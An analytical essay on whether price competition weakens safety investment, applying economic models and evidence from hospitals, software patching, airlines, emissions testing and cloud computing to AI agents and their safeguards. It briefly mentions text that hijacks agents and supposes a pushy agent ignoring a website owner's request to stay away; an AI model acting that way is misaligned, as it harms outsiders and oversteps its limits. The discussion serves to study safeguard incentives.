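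Tsoy argues that a rival provider lowers the access fee by giving firms a better alternative in negotiations, but doesn't change anyone's best level of safety investment. This would be another case in which prices fall because margins shrink, without a loss of protection. The result requires switching between providers to be difficult. If firms could switch freely, providers would undercut one another until fees covered only the cost of running the model. They would then be unable to recover what they spent on safety training and would leave the market.

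Developers who buy tokens switch models easily, so their part of the market is close to that dangerous case. Providers have stayed in this part of the market partly because investors cover their losses and partly because their models still differ in ability. Firms can also switch to free open-weight models, but a firm that does so loses the benefit of the original provider's safety training and has to replace it.

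Tsoy models only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training, and explicitly excludes catastrophic harm. He also assumes that the firms are alike and that no firm gains enough from AI to drive the others out. His results therefore apply better to a mature market with several similar competitors than to one in which a new agent could make the rest obsolete.

### Racing to be first

Warnings that competition undermines AI safety are often about speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious rival. Price plays no part in this, since companies can rush or take their time whether their margins are large or small. Much of the theoretical work on AI competition, including the models that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on, describes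 races of this kind, so its warnings don't automatically apply to a price war.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model how two firms decide when to release products that might be unsafe. A firm can release its product immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend a period testing it first. If both products end up on the market, the firm that released first keeps the larger share.

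Suppose each product has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 10 in damages from an unsafe one. Testing always reveals whether a product is safe. Releasing without testing loses the firm 0.1 on average in the first period, since it has a 90 percent chance of earning 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. Two firms that acted together would test before releasing.

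Suppose that arriving first means keeping 70 percent of a shared market instead of 50. If the risks are independent, there is an 81 percent chance that both products are safe and the firms share the market. The head start is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16, more than the expected loss of 0.1. Both firms release untested products, so neither gets a head start.

If the first firm to arrive secures only 60 percent of the market, its head start is worth 0.08. A firm then rushes only if it expects its rival to rush, because the two would split the first-period loss. If the first firm secures 55 percent, both firms test. The outcome depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, but firms are also more likely to rush when their products are built on similar technology. The products then tend to be safe or unsafe together, which makes it more likely that the firms will have to share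 a market later.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. If testing is unreliable and the two products carry similar risks, each firm would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may wait even when they would earn more in total by releasing. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product increases, the typical problem changes from rushing to excessive waiting. At very high risk there is no distortion, because neither firm wants to release early.

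*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a longer race, in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

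When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, more resources for each firm can reduce the risk because some of the extra goes into safety, but above it, more resources increase the risk. A price war that reduced developers' revenue could therefore raise the risk in a small field and lower it in a crowded one.

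Cheaper computing has a similarly mixed effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety depends on three numbers:

- *α* is the percentage by which safety improves when a developer puts 1 percent more computing into it.
- *β* is the same measure for performance.
- *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent, because more capable systems are harder to make safe.

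When the developers are alike, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and cheaper computing leads each developer to double what it spends on both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). They rise by 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent if *θ* is 1.5, because the added performance then increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. Jensen and colleagues found the rule by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so it is a robust pattern but has not been proved.

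In formal models, a large enough subsidy to one developer can also make disaster very unlikely. Once its competitors can no longer keep up, the subsidised developer has little need to race and can be careful. Smaller subsidies can backfire by pushing the competitors to take more risks.

Faster progress in safety research doesn't necessarily end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose risk depends on how far their technology is ahead of available safety measures. Both firms may race at full speed even if safety measures improve almost as fast as the technology can.

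### Which predictions fit agents

De Cornière and Taylor's argument fits attacks on agents better than it fits accidents. An attacker who finds wording that hijacks a popular agent can use it against all of that agent's customers, so a large vendor is a more attractive target. But having more customers doesn't make a vendor's agent more likely to delete the wrong files. For accidents, the version with ordinary quality is the better guide, and in that version informed buyers help.

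Informed buyers probably help against attacks as well, because the number of businesses using agents is growing and a vendor can win many first-time buyers. The surprising prediction that informed buyers weaken security applies to markets without first-time buyers. The prediction that firms invest too little holds in both kinds of market, so it is the safer one to apply to agents.

The model also requires rivals to see each other's security before they set prices. That is plausible for a sandbox, which a competitor can buy and test, but not for monitoring on a vendor's own servers. If nobody could observe a firm's security, improving it would not trigger a price war. The firm would compare the cost of improving security with its own losses, and with the original numbers it would fix 50 percent of its vulnerabilities instead of 37 percent.

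Secrecy helps in that calculation only because the firm still suffers the full damage from every successful attack. When customers can't trace a failure to the vendor, the vendor suffers less damage. If that damage, Δ, falls from 1 to 0.25, a firm whose security nobody can see fixes 20 percent of its vulnerabilities, while the efficient share is 43 percent. In the same model, cutting the firms' profits nearly in half through closer competition had no effect on security. For agents, this suggests that a vendor's safeguards may depend more on its share of the damage than on its profit margin.

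Neither price model includes harm to outsiders. De Cornière and Taylor count losses to the firm and its customers, and the firms in Tsoy's model respond only to costs they bear themselves. A vendor in either model has no reason to protect the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, so even the spending levels that are efficient in these models are too low for agents that act on other people's systems.

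The prediction that firms protect more when protection gets cheaper should carry over well to AI safeguards. In de Cornière and Taylor's example, halving the cost of security leads firms to fix 54 percent of their vulnerabilities instead of 37 percent, while spending only 7 percent more. Anthropic's newer classifiers fit this pattern, since they are much cheaper to run and harder to defeat than the earlier ones.

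Tsoy's distinction between falling costs and new competitors applies most directly to safeguards that a vendor pays for once, such as designing a sandbox, testing it against attacks or training a classifier. These become more worthwhile as sales grow. Tokens passing through Vercel's gateway more than doubled between April and October 2026, far above the 31 percent growth that would offset a doubling of competitors in the example. Tokens are an imperfect measure of sales, because agents also took on longer tasks, but a growing market should still keep these safeguards worthwhile even if margins fall considerably.

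The racing models apply only if the first vendor to release gains a lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues expect that advantage to come from the data that early users provide and from the difficulty of switching once an agent knows a customer's habits. The first vendor gets little of either from developers who can change models with one setting. These developers, who put the most pressure on prices, therefore give vendors the least reason to rush. Customers of business agents find it harder to leave, so their vendors may be more tempted to release early than to charge low prices.

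Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A vendor can switch off an agent in minutes but may not be able to recover data the agent has already leaked. Many agents run on the same few AI models, so their risks are closely related. In Choi and colleagues' model, this makes both rushing and waiting for others more likely.

None of these models deals well with safeguards that cost money on every task, such as human review. In De Cornière and Taylor's model and in Tsoy's, firms pay for security in advance.

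Catalini, Hui and Wu's model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) centres on human checking. The cost of automating a task keeps falling with the cost of computing, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens. Companies eventually find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody has verified, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk. Cheaper computing can cause this even without a price war. A price fall caused by lower costs can therefore weaken protection that relies on human attention, although it strengthens protection in Tsoy's model.

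Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can fill the gap, because a model that checks another model may miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so their doubt may be too pessimistic for routine approvals. Their concern is stronger for work that requires knowledge of the business. Experts learn to judge such work by doing simpler versions of it, and Catalini and colleagues warn that companies are now giving those simpler tasks to agents. If so, there could be fewer capable reviewers just as more work needs them.

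## Evidence from hospitals, software and other industries

In economic models, competition can strengthen or weaken protection, depending on what buyers can see, who bears the damage and why prices fell. Agents are too new to have a long record of prices and failures, but hospitals have one. English hospitals are especially useful to study because the government introduced competition twice, and the second time hospitals did not compete on price.

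### English hospitals that competed on price

In 1991 the National Health Service (NHS) began making its hospitals compete for contracts. Local health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for their patients with public money, and could bargain over price and quality. These buyers knew what they paid and how long patients waited, but the government published no hospital death rates until 1999. A company that buys an agent to serve its customers is in a similar position, because it pays for the agent but its customers experience the quality of the service.

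*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) compared 202 hospitals by the share of emergency heart-attack patients who died there within 30 days. This measure is useful because heart attacks are common, good treatment saves lives, and emergency patients have little chance to choose a hospital. Between 1995 and 1998, an average of 19 percent died. The rate was higher where more hospitals served the same population within a 30-minute drive. A hospital at the 75th percentile for competition had a death rate 0.9 percentage points higher than one at the 25th percentile, or about three more deaths a year at the average hospital, which admitted about 320 of these patients annually.

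The weakness of this comparison is that it doesn't track changes over time. Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, where patients tend to be poorer and sicker. Propper and her co-authors adjusted for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and the type of hospital, but they couldn't rule out the effects of differences they hadn't measured.

A later study got around much of this problem by following hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. If city patients were simply sicker, the gap in death rates between competitive and uncompetitive areas should have stayed roughly constant. But the working-paper version, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), finds that the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. It estimates that the increase in deaths linked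 to competition more than cancelled out the reduction from new technology over the period.

The published version of *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) reports that hospitals with more competition cut their waiting times while their heart-attack death rates got worse. Buyers wanted shorter waits and could check whether they were getting them. Hospitals therefore had good reason to spend money on shorter queues, which could win a contract, and little reason to spend it on heart care that no buyer could measure.

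Heart-attack deaths measure only a small part of what a hospital does, and shorter waits have value too. The 2003 version concedes that overall quality could have risen if hospitals improved the services for which they were competing. But this offers little reassurance about agent safeguards, which resemble heart-attack care more than the shorter waits that hospitals were competing to offer.

NHS hospitals also had to set prices equal to average costs and could not carry a surplus into the next year, so a hospital that wanted to charge less had to spend less. The 1990s evidence therefore best matches a vendor with neither a profit margin nor patient investors to absorb a price cut.

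These hospitals may not have competed very hard. Propper, Burgess and Green review earlier work which found that market forces had only a fairly weak effect on the prices hospitals charged family doctors. Either a little price competition was enough to harm hidden quality, or something else about competitive areas contributed to the deaths.

### The same health service with fixed prices

In 2006 the NHS tried competition again, this time with the government setting a price for nearly every treatment. Patients who needed planned care could choose among several hospitals. A hospital earned more by attracting more patients, but it could no longer attract them by charging less.

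*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003, before the reform, and in 2007, after it. It measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. A hospital with no rivals scores 10,000 and four equal hospitals score 2,500, so a lower score means more competition. In 2003, as in the 1990s, death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals. By 2007 the pattern had reversed. After the reform, a 10 percent lower score was associated with a 2.46 percent lower death rate from heart attacks. The average rate was 13.2 percent, so the difference was about a third of a percentage point.

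Hospitals in competitive areas achieved this without spending more. Hospitals that had low death rates before the reform also gained more patients afterwards than those with high rates, so patients or their doctors seem to have responded to quality. As a check, Gaynor and his co-authors ran the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect.

In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues found a similar result in the records of more than 400,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Until mid-2006, death rates fell at about the same speed in competitive and uncompetitive areas. After that, they fell faster where competition was stronger, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of competition. Replacing two equal hospitals with four would have sped up the fall by 0.39 percentage points a year.

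The improvement in heart-attack care is surprising, because hospitals were competing for planned operations and ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital. Cooper and his co-authors think competition led to better management, which helped every department. They cite a study by Bloom and others in which hospitals whose management was one standard deviation better had heart-attack death rates 0.66 percentage points lower.

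Hidden quality can therefore improve as a by-product of quality that buyers notice. Some agent safeguards might benefit in this way. For example, a vendor that improves its session logs to help developers find bugs also makes attacks easier to investigate. A classifier that silently blocks rare attacks is less likely to benefit, because it does nothing else for the customer.

The gains after 2006 are less certain than the two original studies suggest. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues retested the reform with data up to early 2011 in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (2018). Heart attacks come in several types, with average death rates from about 3 to 10 percent, and the mix of types can change over time. Hospitals may also have begun to record illnesses differently once their income depended on what they recorded. After allowing for both, Moscelli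 and colleagues estimated that the reform lowered the heart-attack death rate by 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56.

The same study found a clearer benefit for people with broken hips, whose death rate fell by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 3.5 percent, and no clear effect for stroke patients. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes later research on heart bypass surgery, which found that patients became more responsive to quality after the reform and fewer of them died. Together, the studies give good reason to think that competition stopped doing harm once prices were fixed, but whether it saved many heart-attack patients is still disputed.

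### How well the two reforms isolate price

Of the evidence here, the two English reforms come closest to showing how price competition itself affects protection. Hospitals bargained over prices in the 1990s but could not after 2006, and this was the biggest change in the rules. Both reforms involved the same health service, many of the same hospitals and the same measure of quality, and patients paid nothing under either. A comparison between industries, such as airlines and software, mixes the effect of price competition with every other difference between them.

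The two reforms differed in other ways, though. Propper (2013), in *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, points out that the later one came with far more published information about quality and stronger incentives for hospital managers. Patients and their family doctors now chose the hospital, whereas before, an authority signed a contract for a whole district. NHS spending was also rising fast, but it rose in competitive and uncompetitive areas alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

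Propper, who worked on both sets of studies, credited fixed prices in a 2010 article for Research in Public Policy and warned that a free-for-all would bring back the problems of the 1990s. Three years later she gave more weight to information. The two explanations are hard to separate because a buyer who can't judge quality will choose by price, and fixing the price leaves that buyer to choose by whatever signs of quality exist.

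Published death rates alone would probably not have been enough to guide the choice of hospital. Only 29 percent of the hospitals in the best tenth for heart-attack death rates in 1995–96 were still there a year later, mostly because a few more or fewer deaths can move a hospital far up or down the ranking. Family doctors had better information because each sent many patients to hospital and heard how they got on, which gave them experience that no single patient had. A consultancy that installs agents for dozens of clients could advise agent buyers in the same way, since each buyer may see only one serious failure in several years.

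### When a fixed price is too low

American evidence mostly agrees with the English results after 2006. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, sets the prices it pays hospitals. In 2000 Kessler and McClellan estimated that heart-attack death rates among Medicare patients were 3.4 percentage points lower in the least concentrated quarter of markets than in the most concentrated quarter. Gaynor and colleagues calculate a gap of 3.6 points from their English estimates.

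In 2003, Gowrisankaran and Town found the reverse of the English pattern in the Los Angeles area. Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia, for whom hospitals are paid fixed prices, were more likely to die where hospitals competed harder for them. Deaths were lower where hospitals competed harder for patients of health maintenance organisations, private insurers that negotiate prices with hospitals.

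The likely explanation is that the fixed price was too low. According to Cooper and colleagues, Gowrisankaran and Town argue that Medicare underpaid Californian hospitals for treating heart attacks. If a treatment costs $11,000 and the government pays $10,000, a hospital loses $1,000 on every patient its reputation attracts. A hospital with rivals can drive those patients to its rivals by providing worse care, whereas the only hospital in town will get them anyway. The study covers one metropolitan area. It also assumes that a hospital treats all its patients equally well, as *Competition and quality indicators in the health care sector* notes, so it can't show whether hospitals neglect particular patients.

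It still adds an important condition, that competition on quality works only if the extra customers are worth having. Agent subscriptions can fail to meet that condition even at a fixed monthly price. A customer who pays $100 a month and uses $150 worth of computing is like a patient whose care costs more than the hospital is paid for it, and the vendor gains nothing today by offering that customer better monitoring. Unless its investors will pay for growth, the vendor has less reason to protect its heaviest users than its lightest ones, though the heaviest users give agents the most opportunities to do damage.

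### Patient data

Computer security is closer to agent safeguards than heart care is. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) counted about 200 reported data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 and compared 380 urban areas. A 100-point rise in the concentration index was associated with 5 percent fewer breaches. An area with four equal hospitals would therefore have about 23 percent fewer breaches than an otherwise similar area with five.

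Hospitals facing more competition were also more likely to train junior doctors and have medical school ties. Patients can see both, and many take them as signs of quality. The study's explanation is that these hospitals moved money from data security to things patients notice. English hospitals appear to have made a similar choice in the 1990s when they prioritised shorter waiting times.

The headline figure of 23 percent needs caution because it is based on breaches per area. If every hospital has the same chance of a breach, an area with four hospitals will have 20 percent fewer breaches than one with five, which is most of the 23 percent. Large hospitals have more breaches than small ones, so the effect of counting by area is probably smaller than this, but it could still account for a good part of the result.

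Comparing individual hospitals avoids this problem, but the evidence from that comparison is much weaker. Hospitals in competitive areas were still more likely to have a breach in all six versions of the analysis, but the link was statistically significant only in the version that did not adjust for the size of the hospital or the city. About four fifths of the areas had no reported breach, which leaves little to compare. The study is slight evidence that competition weakens data security, and is much less solid than the English work on death rates.

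Patients can punish a hospital for a breach only after they learn of it. By August 2011, laws in 46 American states required hospitals to tell the people affected. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used a matched sample of 761 hospitals and found that patients did not go elsewhere in the short term after a breach. But hospitals that accumulated breaches over three years lost outpatient visits and admissions, and the loss was significant only in competitive markets. Hospitals with repeated breaches may also be badly run in other ways that drive patients away, and matching only partly corrects for this.

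Competition may give hospitals a reason to neglect security and also make neglect more expensive. The two findings are compatible because a hospital that cuts security spending saves money immediately, while its patients start to leave only after several failures, when a different manager may be in charge. In places without competition, patients have nowhere else to go, so the hospital loses little even after repeated failures.

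The punishment that Kwon and co-authors measured depended on having a rival hospital to switch to and on a law that required hospitals to disclose their failures. An agent vendor may escape similar punishment if its customers have no rival to switch to or if no law requires disclosure.

### Software patches

Part of software companies' security work is visible to the public, because anyone can see how long they take to release a patch, an update that fixes a known flaw. Different products often contain the same flaw, for instance because their makers borrowed the same code, and the number of companies affected varies from flaw to flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) therefore compared how fast companies patched flaws they shared with more or fewer other companies.

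Vendors released patches faster when other companies shared the flaw, whether those companies were direct rivals or sold entirely different products. Competition for customers can't explain the effect among companies that aren't rivals, but the risk of attack can. When one company releases a patch, attackers can use it to find the flaw, which puts the other affected companies' customers in greater danger. A slow vendor also looks bad when customers can see that others fixed the same problem weeks earlier.

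Web browser makers, by contrast, patched flaws more slowly between 2007 and 2016 when the market was less concentrated, and so more competitive. The advantage of concentration shrank, however, when one maker became too dominant.

The difference comes partly from what "more competition" means. In the study of shared flaws, it means more companies with the same problem to fix, while in the browser market it means users are spread more evenly over several products. Browsers are also free to users and earn money from advertising, so each maker's income depends on how many users it has. A patch costs the same to write however many users a browser has, so a larger maker has more to gain from writing it. But a very dominant maker is less likely to lose users, because they have fewer alternatives.

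The browser result is also indirect evidence against one prediction of de Cornière and Taylor's model, that tougher competition leads firms funded by advertising to invest more in security. It is indirect because competition in that part of the model gets tougher as products become more alike, whereas the browser data measure market shares.

Patch speed is an imperfect measure of protection, because a company can patch quickly after plenty of practice fixing its own careless code, or by rushing out a fix that doesn't work. Both sets of results also provide little evidence about price competition, since browsers are free and the work on shared flaws was based on the number of companies rather than their prices.

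The finding on shared flaws is more useful for agents, because text that hijacks one agent may well hijack others built on the same model. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that when one vendor announces a fix for such a flaw, other vendors with the same flaw will fix it sooner, even those in other lines of business. This pressure depends on the fix being public and dated, and changes to the monitoring on a vendor's servers leave no such record.

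### Airline profits and emissions tests

The evidence from hospitals and software companies shows what happens when competition changes. Rose's 1990 study bears more directly on profit margins. It linked airlines' profits to their safety, using data on accidents and other safety incidents at 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986.

Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers, destroy expensive aircraft and make the news. If thin profits can weaken safety even at airlines, they could do more damage in industries where failures are less visible. But bad management could cause both an airline's losses and its accidents, and serious accidents are so rare that a handful can change the result. The link between low profits and worse safety was strongest among smaller carriers, which fits the theory that large companies have more reputation to protect.

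Customers in all these industries want more protection than they can easily check, but in some other markets customers want less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. When a station passes a car that should have failed, the driver saves the cost of a repair and other people breathe the exhaust.

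Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which tempted them to be lenient. The price of a test was restricted, so stations had little room to compete by charging less and could compete by being lenient instead. The study infers leniency from pass rates, and some of the difference could come from cleaner cars in areas with many stations. But cleaner cars can't easily explain why customers whose cars failed left more often where they had more choice.

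Fixing prices helped English patients because they and their doctors wanted good care. It could not help the people who breathe exhaust fumes, because the drivers choosing a testing station wanted a lenient emissions test. Better information would have made matters worse, because drivers who knew which stations were lenient would have gone to them.

### Where agent safeguards fit

The table lists the conditions in each case and what happened to quality or protection as competition increased or, for airlines, as profits fell. The last four rows match agent safeguards to the most similar cases, so their final column is a prediction.

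| Case | Price | Can buyers see the quality? | Who is harmed | Effect on quality or protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals in the 1990s, waiting times | Negotiated | Yes | Patients | Better |
| English hospitals in the 1990s, heart-attack care | Negotiated | No | Patients | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Partly | Patients | Better or unchanged |
| Los Angeles hospitals, Medicare | Fixed, probably below cost | Poorly | Patients | Worse |
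| Los Angeles hospitals, private insurers | Negotiated | Poorly | Patients | Better |
| American hospitals, data security | Mostly negotiated or set by Medicare | Only after a breach | Patients | Worse, on weak evidence |
| Software with shared flaws | Set by vendors | Yes, from patch dates | Customers | Better |
| Web browsers | Zero | Yes, from patch dates | Users | Worse |
| Airlines | Regulated until 1978, then free | Crashes yes, maintenance no | Passengers and airlines | Worse as profits fell |
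| Emissions tests | Restricted | Yes, and they want leniency | The public | Worse |
| Agent sandboxes | Set by vendors | Yes, by testing | Mostly deployers | Probably holds up |
| Monitoring by agent vendors | Set by vendors | No | Deployers and their customers | Probably worse |
| Human review by deployers | Paid in wages | By the deployer, not its customers | Deployers and their customers | Depends on the deployer's own market |
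| Limits that protect outsiders | Set by vendors | Yes, and some want leniency | Outsiders | Probably worse |

Deployers can test a sandbox before signing a contract, so its quality is observable, as hospital waiting times were in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because few deployers run such tests, whereas everyone on a waiting list knows how long the wait is.

Buyers bargain over the price of monitoring on a vendor's servers but can't see its quality, as with heart-attack care in the 1990s. The warning that price competition can weaken this monitoring is the best supported in the table, because the English study that followed hospitals over time is stronger than the work on data breaches or airlines. It applies to vendors that have no margin left and whose monitoring costs haven't fallen, since the hospitals had no margin to absorb lower prices and heart care didn't become forty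 times cheaper to provide, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

The deployer's own staff carry out human review, so the pressure to cut it comes from the deployer's rivals. If shoppers can't tell whether anyone checks refunds, an online shop that competes on price has the same reason to skimp on those checks as a hospital had to skimp on heart care. A law firm has less reason to skimp on review if its clients read every page its agent drafts.

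Limits that protect outsiders, such as the stranger on the gym's waiting list, resemble the emissions tests. If users benefit from a pushy agent, vendors competing for them will be tempted to provide one, for example by letting it ignore a website owner's request to stay away. Fixed prices would not remove the temptation, since the testing stations gave in to it when the law capped their prices.

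## Cloud computing: two decades of price cuts and what happened to security

Cloud computing is a closer precedent for agents than hospitals or airlines. Cloud providers rent out processors, storage and databases over the internet and charge by use, much as model providers charge by the token. They have cut prices dozens of times since 2006, and customers who trust them with sensitive data can't inspect the data centres' security themselves.

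### The cloud price war

Amazon launched its cloud business, AWS, in 2006 with storage at 15 cents per gigabyte per month. AWS reports that it cut this price by 80 percent over the next decade. Mangalindan (2014) counted 44 price cuts at AWS by July 2014, when many customers' bills were less than a dollar a month. By December there had been 46, according to The Register's *Google?* (2014).

The fiercest round of price cuts came in March 2014. Google announced large cuts on March 25, AWS announced its own the next day, and Microsoft followed within days. In AIwire's *AWS Counters Google With Its Own Price Cuts* (2014), Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, played down the competition and said that AWS passes savings in its own costs on to customers. The head of AWS in the UK told The Register that none of AWS's 46 price cuts had been a response to rivals.

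Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, suspect otherwise. They collected AWS's posted prices from 2009 to 2016 and adjusted them for quality, because the machines on offer kept getting better. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, they estimated an equation of this form for computing:

ln(price) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(processor power) + *b*₂ ln(memory) + *b*₃ ln(disk space) + … + *d* × (later quarter) + error

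The *b* terms show how the price varies with each feature. "Later quarter" is 1 for prices from the second of the two quarters and 0 for the first, so *d* measures how much the price changed for a machine with the same features. Linking these changes gives a price index. In early 2014 AWS replaced most of its machine types with much better ones at similar posted prices, and this appears in the index as a 28 percent price cut.

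The table shows the total falls implied by the indexes. For storage, it follows the price of a customer's first terabyte.

| AWS service | Start of series to end of 2013 | Next three years | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (from 2009) | −22% | −38% | −51% |
| Databases (from 2010) | −13% | −56% | −62% |
| Storage (from 2009) | −43% | −73% | −85% |

All three prices fell much faster after 2013. Byrne and colleagues think AWS was partly reacting to Microsoft and Google, which began posting their cloud prices online in 2014. The indexes use list prices, which leave out discounts for large or advance purchases, so many customers paid less.

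The index's quality adjustment covers features such as speed and memory but not security. If AWS had monitored its systems less closely and passed the savings on to customers, the index would have recorded a price cut on an unchanged product. Nothing suggests that AWS did this, but quality-adjusted prices can't rule it out.

*Summary of final decision* (2025), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that some cloud services have become more expensive in recent years and others cheaper.

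### Lower costs or thinner margins?

Amazon first published AWS's profits in April 2015, with figures going back to 2013. The early figures in the table come from Channel Futures (2015) and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon breaks out AWS figures in Q1 results* (2015). The later ones come from the CMA's *Appendix E*, Amazon (2026) and Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The operating margin is the share of sales left after running costs, before interest and tax.

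| Period | AWS operating margin |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 22% |
| January to March 2014 | 23% |
| April to September 2014 | 8% |
| October to December 2014 | 17% |
| January to March 2015 | 17% |
| 2017 | 25% |
| 2020 | 30% |
| 2023 | 27% |
| 2024 | 37% |
| 2025 | 35% |
| July to September 2026 | 39% |

In April to September 2014, the two quarters after the March price cuts, operating income was $175 million on sales of $2.17 billion, and the margin was about a third of what it had been. These figures are the annual totals in Channel Futures minus the first and last quarters.

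By a rough calculation, thinner margins accounted for more of the price cuts than lower costs did. Suppose computing that sold for a dollar before the price war sold for 72 cents afterwards, in line with the index, and that AWS's overall margins applied to it. AWS would have spent 77 cents providing it and kept 23 before the cuts, then spent 66 cents and kept 6 afterwards. Lower costs would therefore account for 11 cents of the 28-cent cut and thinner margins for the other 17. The true split is uncertain because AWS was also building new data centres, which lowers the margin until customers fill them. But if AWS had only been passing on savings, its margin should not have fallen this far.

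Jassy's explanation fits the figures better over a longer period. By the end of 2016, the same dollar's worth of computing sold for about 62 cents. At the 25 percent margin AWS earned in 2017, it would have cost 47 cents to provide, down from 78 cents in 2013. Lower costs account for about 31 cents of the 38-cent price drop, and lower profit for about 6. AWS attributes its savings to cheaper hardware, lower power consumption and more efficient operations.

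Some of the later rise in margins comes from accounting. In 2020 and 2022, AWS lengthened its estimates of how long its servers last, which spreads their cost over more years and raises the profit reported in each. The CMA found that a similar change by Google in 2023 improved the previous year's cloud margin by four percentage points. An effect of that size is too small to explain AWS's recovery. The CMA calculates that every year since 2015 AWS has earned more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors need for the risk they take.

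The cloud's two decades of price cuts therefore include only one visible episode in which much of the reduction came from thinner margins at AWS. That episode lasted less than a year, and AWS made a profit throughout.

### Shared responsibility and free defaults

Cloud providers split security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. Customers protect what they put on those machines, including by deciding who can open their files.

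If the online shop with the tax bug stores its customers' invoices on AWS, AWS has to stop other tenants from reading them. But if someone at the shop sets the folder to "public", anyone who finds the address can download the invoices, and under this division the shop is responsible for the mistake. The price of storage doesn't include the staff time needed to check such settings.

Large companies make these mistakes too. In 2019 an attacker got through a badly configured firewall that the American bank Capital One ran on AWS and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. Those people had no say in which cloud provider the bank used or how the firewall was set up. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million.

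Providers have since taken over some of this work. In January 2023, AWS began automatically encrypting all new files in its main storage service at no extra charge. Encryption protects the shop's invoices if someone steals a disk, but not if the shop has made them public, because AWS decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. Since April 2023, AWS has also guarded against that mistake by blocking public access to new storage areas unless the customer deliberately allows it.

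These protections improved after years of falling prices, so cheap storage didn't prevent them. But they arrived about 17 years after the service opened, and they were easy to give away because a blocked setting costs the provider almost nothing to maintain and suits most customers. Protections that providers could sell developed differently.

### The logs that Microsoft charged for

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government, reconstructed the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

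The hackers had stolen a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used it to sign tokens, which show a mail system that a user has logged in. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open government and business accounts as well.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for a premium licence called G5 that included a log of access to its mailboxes. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that alerted them to unusual activity in the log. The rule had produced false alarms before, but when it went off on June 16 the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By then the hackers had been inside some accounts for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the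 State Department alone.

The Commerce Department had a cheaper licence without this log. It upgraded after the attack, but Microsoft had never collected the earlier records, so the department couldn't fully establish what the hackers had done. British victims also lacked the log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check Microsoft's account of events. The US cyber security agency, CISA, re-created the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log, so any victim with the premium licence could have had the evidence.

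Selling the log separately let customers who strongly needed it buy a good product, but one customer's log also protected others. The State Department's warning led Microsoft to the other 21 organisations, none of which had helped pay for the department's log.

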